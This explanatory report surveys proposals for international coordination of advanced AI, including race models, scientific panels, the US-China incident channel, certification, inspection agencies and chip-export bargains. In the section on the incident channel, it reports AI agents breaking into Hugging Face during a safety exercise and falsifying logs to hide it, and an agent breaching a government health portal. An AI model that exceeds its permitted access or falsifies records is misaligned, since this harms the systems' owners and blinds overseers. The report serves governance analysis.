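# International coordination of advanced AI development: the options and the expert surveys behind them

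## The problem and the range of institutions proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though the term has no settled definition. Companies in a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China, are trying to build it. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments, international bodies and researchers have proposed many ways for states to coordinate this work. The proposals range from scientific panels that would only inform governments to treaties that would stop the most advanced development. Proposals between these extremes include common safety standards, inspection agencies and joint laboratories.

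### Why other states care

AI built in one country can harm people in others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals as well as help discover drugs, and that criminals could use them to find weaknesses in software. Someone in one country can use such a system against a target in another. A government that regulates its own developers strictly may therefore still face harm from what other governments allow.

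Governments also fear falling behind. If AI brings wealth and military power, a state that slows its own developers may hand both to a rival, and Ho and colleagues noted that opponents of regulation were already citing national competitiveness. Later claims go further. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons, and a government that agrees with him will not slow development merely because others ask.

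Most states have no prospect of building such systems and worry instead about whether they will get to use them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, costs more to develop than many societies can afford. Ho and colleagues add that private developers may neglect a poor country's languages and needs, or charge more than it can afford. Widening access conflicts with preventing misuse, because it also gives more people dangerous abilities. An arrangement that satisfies a state with frontier developers may therefore offer little to a state without them.

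### A race between two states

Economists and political scientists often reduce the fear of falling behind to a two-player game. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two states each choose between pausing advanced AI development and racing ahead. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff, and the second is state B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
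| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan's payoffs assume that each state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. A state that races alone gains full control; otherwise the two split it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each state therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A state that races alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, but what matters is the order of the four payoffs.

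Suppose neither state can see what the other is doing. A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1.0 each, although both would get 2.5 if they paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause does not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise in secret.

Now suppose each state has some chance of catching the other cheating in time to restart its own programme. The threat to restart is believable because restarting yields 1.0, compared with 0.6 for not restarting. A state that cheats receives 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not, while honest restraint yields 2.5. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than restraint if the probability of detection is above 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

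This result is encouraging but narrow, because monitoring makes an agreement possible without guaranteeing one. At that level of monitoring, a state that cheats still goes undetected about 68 per cent of the time. A state will also sign only if monitoring lowers its payoff by less than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. And even with monitoring, a mutual race remains a stable outcome, because if A expects B to race whatever happens, A's best reply is to race too.

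Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because they think each state prefers mutual restraint even to winning and races only if it expects the other to. They argue that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also be powerful enough to provoke a preventive attack, escape its makers' control or wreck the political system of the country that built it. In Gan's formula, raising the chance of catastrophe from a lone racer from 20 to 35 per cent cuts the payoff from racing alone from 3.2 to 2.45, just under the 2.5 from mutual restraint. A state would then gain nothing by racing while the other held back, but it could still fear that the other would race, which is why Katzke and Futerman still want states to verify each other's conduct.

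Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out where one game turns into the other. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and measure the cost of losing control of a superintelligence against the benefit of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas yield two thresholds. A mutual pause becomes stable once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if its rival raced. (The work is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

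Human extinction is presumably much worse than 8.9 times the value of winning, so a government that believed the 15 per cent figure would already have stopped, with or without a treaty. Governments evidently either do not believe the figure or do not weigh the outcomes this way, and Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the cost they perceive. The case for any particular institution therefore depends partly on what governments believe about the risk. An agreement needs inspectors and a credible response to cheating if governments think the risk is small, but it may mainly need to provide reassurance if they think the risk is large.

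### What an international arrangement can do

The proposals combine a short list of functions:

- **Building shared knowledge** of what AI can do and what risks it brings.
- **Setting rules**, from voluntary standards to legal limits.
- **Checking compliance** with those rules.
- **Enforcing them**, for instance by withholding chips or market access.
- **Developing AI jointly**, or researching its safety together.
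- **Sharing benefits** with countries that could not build the technology themselves.

Ho and colleagues divide the same ground into eight functions and mark which of them would serve which purpose. Against geopolitical rivalry, only two get a plain yes: monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Joint development and shared access get a maybe, while building consensus and setting standards get a no. This fits the two-state game, where knowing more about AI in general does nothing to show A what B is up to. (Shared knowledge could still matter indirectly, by changing how dangerous both governments think a race is.)

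Ho and colleagues assembled four possible institutions from these functions, and their list became the first widely used classification in the field. A *Commission on Frontier AI* would establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents include the UN's civil aviation body and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it, like Gavi, the partnership that funds vaccines for poor countries. An *AI Safety Project* would gather researchers and computing power for safety work, as the European laboratory CERN does for particle physics. Ho and colleagues do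 not claim that the list is complete or that their grouping is the best.

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, published the same year, reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them under seven models. The table compares this classification with the first.

| Function | Ho and colleagues | Institute for Law & AI |
|---|---|---|
| Build shared knowledge | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building |
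| Set rules | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation |
| Check compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization (possibly) | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Enforce | No separate institution; control of inputs comes nearest | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Develop AI jointly | AI Safety Project; Frontier AI Collaborative | International joint research |
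| Share benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits or access |
| Respond to emergencies | None | Stabilisation and emergency response |

Researchers still use both classifications. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses them to summarise the field. But the four institutions leave out a good deal, including political forums as bodies in their own right and any arrangements for handling emergencies.

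The largest gap is a halt to development, for which Ho and colleagues offer no institution. The Institute for Law & AI's review mentions bans and moratoria as one tool of enforcement. A halt also appears in a proposal for a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be paired with a worldwide moratorium on systems above a set level of computing power. The gap exists because both maps sort organisations, whereas a halt is an obligation that states could in principle accept without founding an organisation. The review expressly leaves out treaties of that kind. A broader survey by the same institute, *Advanced AI governance*, does list temporary and permanent pauses as a separate type of proposal.

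Newer proposals go further in this direction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists a "Global Compute Pause Button" and a conditional AI safety treaty with mutual verification. It also warns that the international proposals it lists rely on technical mechanisms, such as metering built into chips, that are not yet good enough.

Both maps also leave out options that require no new institution. A state can regulate at home in ways that affect other countries, as export controls on chips do. Governments can also apply existing international law to AI or widen the mandate of an existing body. The Institute for Law & AI's review focuses on new institutions but acknowledges that these less ambitious routes may be easier, since states have recently preferred extending old arrangements to creating new ones.

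### Binding or voluntary, two states or many, one body or several

Proposals with the same function can differ greatly in legal form. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, while a voluntary one, which lawyers call soft law, sets expectations that a state can disregard without breaking the law. Voluntary norms are quicker to agree and sometimes change behaviour, but critics reply that they can produce a shared story and little else. In the two-state game, signing an agreement does not by itself change the payoffs, so a state that cheats successfully still gets 3.2. A treaty is worth the extra effort if it gives inspectors a right of entry or commits the parties to a response when someone cheats. Some authors would start with soft law and strengthen it later, as governments did when they turned the GATT, a loose trade agreement, into the World Trade Organization.

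Which states take part is a separate choice. A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would cover the two leading powers with the fewest negotiators. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player model by the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, and they expect that more players would leave less room for a rational moratorium. But a bilateral deal gives everyone else no voice and no obligation to stay out of the race. Multilateral bodies include more states but move slowly and may settle for whatever the least willing member accepts. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups might handle urgent risks first, but acknowledge that a club of like-minded countries may find it harder to bring in the others later.

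Proposals also differ on how many institutions are needed. Much of the early literature called for some version of an "IAEA for AI", a single agency with broad powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead describes what political scientists call a regime complex, in which several institutions have overlapping tasks and none is in overall charge. This seems to be happening already. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, including the China-backed organisation of its title, and finds that a second centre of AI governance is forming around that organisation. Overlapping institutions allow cooperation to continue when one negotiation fails, but they also let a state join whichever body places the fewest demands on it. This is a serious weakness for inspection, because an inspectorate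 that a leading power has not joined cannot give the other powers the information they most want, which is what that power is doing.

### Why the field turns to expert judgement

No institution for AGI exists, so there is no track record to show which of these options works. Researchers can study the IAEA or the climate panel, but they dispute how comparable these are. The Institute for Law & AI's review found most proposals vague and left their effectiveness to later research. Formal models don't settle the question either, because researchers have to supply the numbers. Gan assumed his, while Roussel and colleagues drew their 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, picking a value between median forecasts of around 5 per cent for extinction and an older survey's 31 per cent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. The field therefore relies on expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting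 experts' judgements so that others can compare and combine them. Formats range from a single questionnaire to the Delphi study, in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Researchers had already used such methods to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. Asking which institution would keep it safe is harder, because the answer depends on politics as well as technology, and few people are expert in both.

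## Scientific panels, dialogues and incident channels

The least demanding options leave every government free to build whatever AI it likes. A scientific panel gathers evidence and reports it. In a dialogue, officials discuss how to respond to that evidence. An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn another that an AI system has done something dangerous. States have now agreed to examples of all three, so there is a short record to judge them by.

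### Three ways to run a scientific panel

Most proposals for an AI panel start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Its member governments elect a bureau of scientists, which picks authors from the nominees of governments and observer organisations. The authors assess published studies rather than doing new research, state their confidence in fixed terms ("very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent) and respond to comments on successive drafts. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and keep a sentence only if none of them objects.

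That last step gives the IPCC its political standing, because a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that her own delegation accepted. It also slows the reports, and the latest cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. Delegates sometimes remove content too, as they did in Berlin in 2014, when they cut charts that sorted countries' emissions by income.

A seven-year reporting cycle would be too slow for AI. The UN's new AI panel estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). At that rate, it would double 12 to 21 times in seven years. Even a yearly report would be about two or three doublings out of date by the time the next one appeared.

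The *International AI Safety Report* does not require government approval, so that it can be published faster. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and his roughly 100 contributors decide the content. An interim edition came out after six months. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. However, no government has accepted the findings sentence by sentence, so a government that dislikes them can ignore them.

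The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 as something of a compromise. The Secretary-General draws up a list of 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly votes on it. The members' reports do not go to governments for approval. The current members come from all five UN regions, and Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

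| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau that governments elect | The chair; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who settles the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
| How often it reports | A full set every five to seven years or more | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |

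The UN design looks the best suited to AI. Every state has a say in who sits on the panel, and no state can hold up a finding. But a vote on the members also lets a government register its opposition, and the United States voted against them in February 2026. If the US government rejects the panel itself, the findings will carry less weight in the country with most of the frontier developers.

None of these designs gives a panel enough access to evidence. Climate scientists measure an atmosphere that everyone shares, but a few companies hold much of what is known about frontier AI. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which policy specialists complained that outsiders see little of how the leading laboratories manage risk beyond what the laboratories choose to publish. A panel that cannot demand documents has the same limited view, even if its members are well chosen.

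### From the Advisory Body's report to Geneva

The UN panel and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both go back to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). This was the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group from government, business, academia and civil society whom the Secretary-General had appointed the year before. Besides polling experts on AI's risks and opportunities, the group made seven institutional recommendations:

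- a scientific panel with a yearly report, quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks;
- a policy dialogue among governments and others, twice a year;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers;
- a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and skills;
- a common framework for the data that developers train AI on;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

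The group thought that states might need a body with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, but it left that question for later and did not ask for an inspection agency.

Governments promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly set up both in one resolution in August 2025. In the process, governments cut the dialogue from two meetings a year to one. Participants in the July discussion noted that the dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, while the panel has three years.

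The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. According to Tanner and colleagues, the report's findings cover seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety. The members estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. They warned that reliable methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do. They also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. On the gap between rich and poor countries, they argued that a country needs not only access to AI but also the infrastructure, skills and public institutions to influence how others develop it.

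For the choice of institutions, the report's most important argument is that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act on it. A panel can shorten that delay, but it cannot decide for governments how much uncertainty to tolerate. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend any policy because they said it would politicise the panel's work. The panel plans to publish briefs before its next report, including one on how well different governance instruments work, which may be more useful than the current report to someone choosing among them.

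Participants in the July discussion thought the panel and the *International AI Safety Report* were converging on the same issues, including biosecurity, job disruption and the loss of individual autonomy. Bengio leads both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. Five researchers, including former Advisory Body member Virginia Dignum, argued within days of publication that the report had not established the panel's independence.

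The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN member states had seats alongside companies, researchers and civil society, which Tanner and colleagues call a first for an international forum on AI. The plenaries dealt with AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system and proposed a pledge on child safety. White House adviser Katie Strickland, representing the US, spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. The session's main result was a better understanding of what each side wanted. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027.

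The consultation before the meeting, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, may be more useful to an institution's designers than the speeches. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. An institution that wants all 193 states as members will therefore probably have to offer them training and computing power before many of them take an interest in inspections.

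Participants in the July discussion, whose names Tanner and colleagues withheld under the meeting's rules, disagreed about Geneva. Some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, and others found the talk abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

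### What the United States and China agreed in September

The two governments did agree on incidents that month, outside the UN. Their negotiators held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had also agreed on an emergency hotline. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm this on 24 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun referred the question to other authorities (TMTPost, *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？*).

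The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington later that week confirmed this. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", as quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. It also announced a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House described much the same outcomes but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Here the term means AI in general.

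At a briefing on 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether this narrow arrangement meant that China, which had long argued for broad, multilateral rules, was moving towards the US approach. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the US, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). China presents the bilateral channel as an addition to the UN process.

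### How the channel could work

Neither government has published a definition of an incident, but two recent cases suggest what the channel would be for. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited both cases when it asked specialists how the channel might operate. The two governments might use it if, for example, a similar agent got into a Chinese hospital's network.

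Analysts differ on whether this counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital down. Triolo's trigger gives earlier warning because it does not require harm, but it would also oblige each government to admit to many trivial intrusions.

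Some dangerous events involve no intrusion. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report about a US intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The output wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and US forces had begun an operation to board it when a senior analyst noticed the error. The commentator infers from the dates that this near miss led to the channel, but neither government has linked the two. The case is still a good test of any definition of an incident, because an honest misreading of bad AI output could start a fight sooner than a hacked website would.

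The US government can warn China about the hospital only if it knows what has happened. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's law SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the federal government early access to new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. China's cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident, but they concern networks rather than AI models that misbehave.

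Even a strict reporting deadline starts only when the company notices the incident. OpenAI stated in its incident report that it discovered on 20 July that its agents had likely played a part in the Hugging Face attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. If something similar happened to the Chinese hospital, Beijing might well know before Washington, and the first call would then come from the victim's side.

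The governments must also agree on when one must notify the other of an incident. The Convention on Early Notification, which states adopted within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, offers a nuclear precedent. It requires a state to give notice when an accident releases radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety. An AI version might require notice when an agent has entered, or may enter, the other country's networks and could do serious harm there. The Huxiu commentator reports that the sticking point is who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security, and whether one side can set the threshold alone. According to the commentator, China insists on reciprocity. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff could handle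 less serious incidents, and Triolo would place them in AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

Deciding what to disclose is perhaps the hardest part. China would want to know whether the break-in was deliberate, whether the agent was still running and how to stop it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by AFP, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Calling it an accident would offer little reassurance, since an attacker would say the same. Sharing logs and helping to shut the agent down would be more convincing. But the logs could reveal what the model can do and which security holes it used, and the recipient could exploit both. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

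A two-country channel also wouldn't cover other countries. It wouldn't require Washington or Beijing to call Australia, for example, although Australia is one of the few countries that have already reported a breach of this kind.

### Whether the channel operates, and what Shenzhen decided

The channel was not operating in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing people who spoke to Reuters, reported that communication still ran largely through direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the week before that the Shenzhen talks would cover ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced models.

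Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The US government had not yet published its own account, and neither side announced that the channel had opened.

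The most concrete claim about the meeting came a day later, from Bessent alone. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his wording varied. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would rule out a drone picking its own target during a battle, but the second might allow it if a commander had approved the operation.

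The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account has only the general line about human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to people, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have extended that principle to a much wider and vaguer class of decisions.

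The US-China AI dialogue continues. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gave the date of the next round as the 27th, evidently of November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Do talks without obligations restrain anyone?

Sceptics can point out that neither government has given up anything. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the summit. A channel also does not oblige either side to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. This kind of channel could not expose cheating in the two-state race described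 earlier, because each side hears only what the other chooses to tell it.

Defenders of the talks mostly accept this and argue that later agreements need a foundation. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could provide that foundation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for now was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such a conversation could matter in itself, because governments' beliefs about the danger affect whether they want to race. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries tested models for the same dangers in the same way, a future inspection agency would have a standard to check against.

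This defence is plausible, but only if each round produces something more definite than the last. The UN process has done this, going from a recommendation to a working panel in under two years. The US-China channel has not yet, as it still had no public definition of an incident and no named office on either side two months after the Washington summit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he also sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

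Running the channel within the trade talks adds a further risk. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so a breakdown over tariffs or chips could shut the channel when the two governments most needed it. The countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

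## International standards, certification and inspection

Some proposals would have states agree on rules for advanced AI and let an international body check compliance. These proposals demand more than a scientific panel or a hotline, which does not oblige any government to control what its companies build. The international body could certify national regulators, following the model of civil aviation, or send its own inspectors to data centres, as the IAEA does to nuclear plants. States could also accept inspection in return for advanced chips, a bargain that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

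| | Certified regulators | Inspection agency | Chips for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | States, which then regulate their developers | States, which must admit inspectors to developers' sites | States that sell advanced chips and states that buy them |
| **What prompts a check** | An application, a periodic review or a serious incident | A declared training run, or signs of an undeclared one | A wish to buy chips, then continued monitoring |
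| **What follows a breach** | Other members restrict trade | The agency reports to governments, which choose a response | Sellers stop deliveries |
| **Why a state would join** | To keep its export markets | To learn what others are doing and get help with the technology | To get chips |

### Certifying regulators

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. Members would agree on minimum standards and write them into national law, and each state's regulator would supervise its own developers. The organisation would examine the law and how well the regulator enforces it. Today's AI certificates apply to companies instead. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor confirms that a company has policies, procedures and accountable people for managing AI (*Global AI Governance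 Overview*, 2025). A company can hold that certificate even if its government would not restrict what it does.

The proposal borrows from the UN bodies for civil aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. All three monitor whether states adopt good rules and, according to Ho and colleagues, sometimes whether states enforce them. The aviation and shipping bodies also deal with incident investigation, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). An AI organisation could do the same and audit a regulator early if something went badly wrong on the regulator's territory.

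Countries that fail an audit would face trade restrictions. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Sanctions often fail because each state would rather leave the cost of imposing them to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, after some lead time. A member that kept buying AI from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

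Suppose a company in Canada plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the level that Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Trager and colleagues leave dealings with developers to national regulators, and Belfield's account of domestic regulation suggests what those dealings might involve. Before training, the company notifies the Canadian regulator and submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The regulator checks the company's security, has independent evaluators test the model during and after training, and then decides whether the company may release it. The international organisation's auditors check whether Canadian law requires these steps and whether the regulator has the staff and independence to refuse, but the organisation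 never sees the model.

Suppose the regulator gives in to pressure and approves the model based on the company's own tests. The auditors might discover this at their next review, months after the release. If Canada did not correct the fault, it would lose its certificate and other members would block products containing Canadian AI. Canadian firms that had nothing to do with the model would lose customers too. This would give them a reason to lobby for a stricter regulator, but the organisation would hesitate to impose such a broad penalty over one model.

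Trager and colleagues see an advantage in the organisation not overseeing developers directly. A state with frontier companies would not have to open them to foreign inspectors who might leak their secrets, and its own regulator could react quickly to a violation. States without enough trained staff could instead ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

The commercial penalty works best on countries that need the members' markets more than the members need their AI. Anti-money-laundering rules show how far such pressure can reach. Ho and colleagues note that many states follow these rules without being full members of the task force, because they consider it in their interest. But the United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and a country that barred every product built on American AI would probably hurt itself more than the United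 States. The scheme therefore needs at least one of the two as a member from early on.

The scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues also covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They expect the serious risks to arise first in private companies and hope that civilian rules will serve as a testing ground for military ones. But a government could take a project out of the scheme by putting it under the defence ministry, and in a race its rival would most want to know about that project.

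### An inspection agency

Belfield's International AI Agency would look directly at companies and their data centres. Like the IAEA, it would have three tasks: developing standards, monitoring compliance, and promoting research and access to the technology. The third is meant to give states without frontier companies a reason to take part. Belfield sees the difference from Trager's organisation as one of degree, since a certifying body could also do some monitoring of firms.

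Under such an agency, Canada would pass on the company's notice of how large the training run is, where it will take place and how the company has assessed the risks. During training, the agency could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be doing undeclared work, and the agency can detect this without learning what the chip is computing. Inspectors could also visit the data centre and open a random selection of racks to check for tampering with the monitoring.

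If the checks show that the company is using far more computing power than it declared, the agency asks Canada for an explanation, and Canada can order the company to stop. The largest training runs take months, so the agency has a chance to act before the model is finished.

If Canada refuses, the agency has little power of its own. As Trager and colleagues point out, the IAEA only refers violations to the UN Security Council. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a response. Three of them are allies of Canada, and the United States and China could each use their own veto.

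An inspection agency is therefore much better at detecting a violation than at punishing one. Detection may be enough in the two-state race described earlier, because a government that wants to restart its own programme in time needs to know about the violation more than it needs a Security Council resolution.

The information is useful only if the agency can inspect the rival. Belfield thought US allies were more likely to form an agency without China than with it, because of the general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. Members of such an agency could be sure of each other's conduct, but would learn nothing from it about Chinese data centres. Ho and colleagues write that states may refuse to join a strict agreement if they suspect others of secretly cheating or think inspections would expose their secrets to an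 adversary.

Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models and agree on good practice, which governments would turn into common standards at AI summits. Monitoring would begin by simply comparing what companies had promised with what they published. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the last stage. The IAEA developed in a similar way. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding. At the same pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have a model agreement in 2040.

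### Chips in return for safeguards

Some proposals add a reward for accepting certification or inspection, because neither is attractive in itself. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty also restricts members' exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not meet the safeguards.

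Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same restriction to the most advanced AI chips. Exporting states would promise to sell them in large quantities only to countries that the inspection agency had found compliant. An importing state would have to regulate its developers, track its chips and allow monitoring. If it broke the rules, deliveries would stop until it complied again. The agreement would restrict importers less than the NPT does, because they could still build frontier AI as long as they followed the rules.

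Two features of the chip market make the bargain practical. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, so the agreement could start with a handful of members. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies, among them Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough for a first register of who owns which chips. Chips also go out of date within a few years or even months, which makes them hard to stockpile. A state that lost access would keep its existing data centres, so it could finish the training run that led to the cutoff, but it would fall behind in the next generation.

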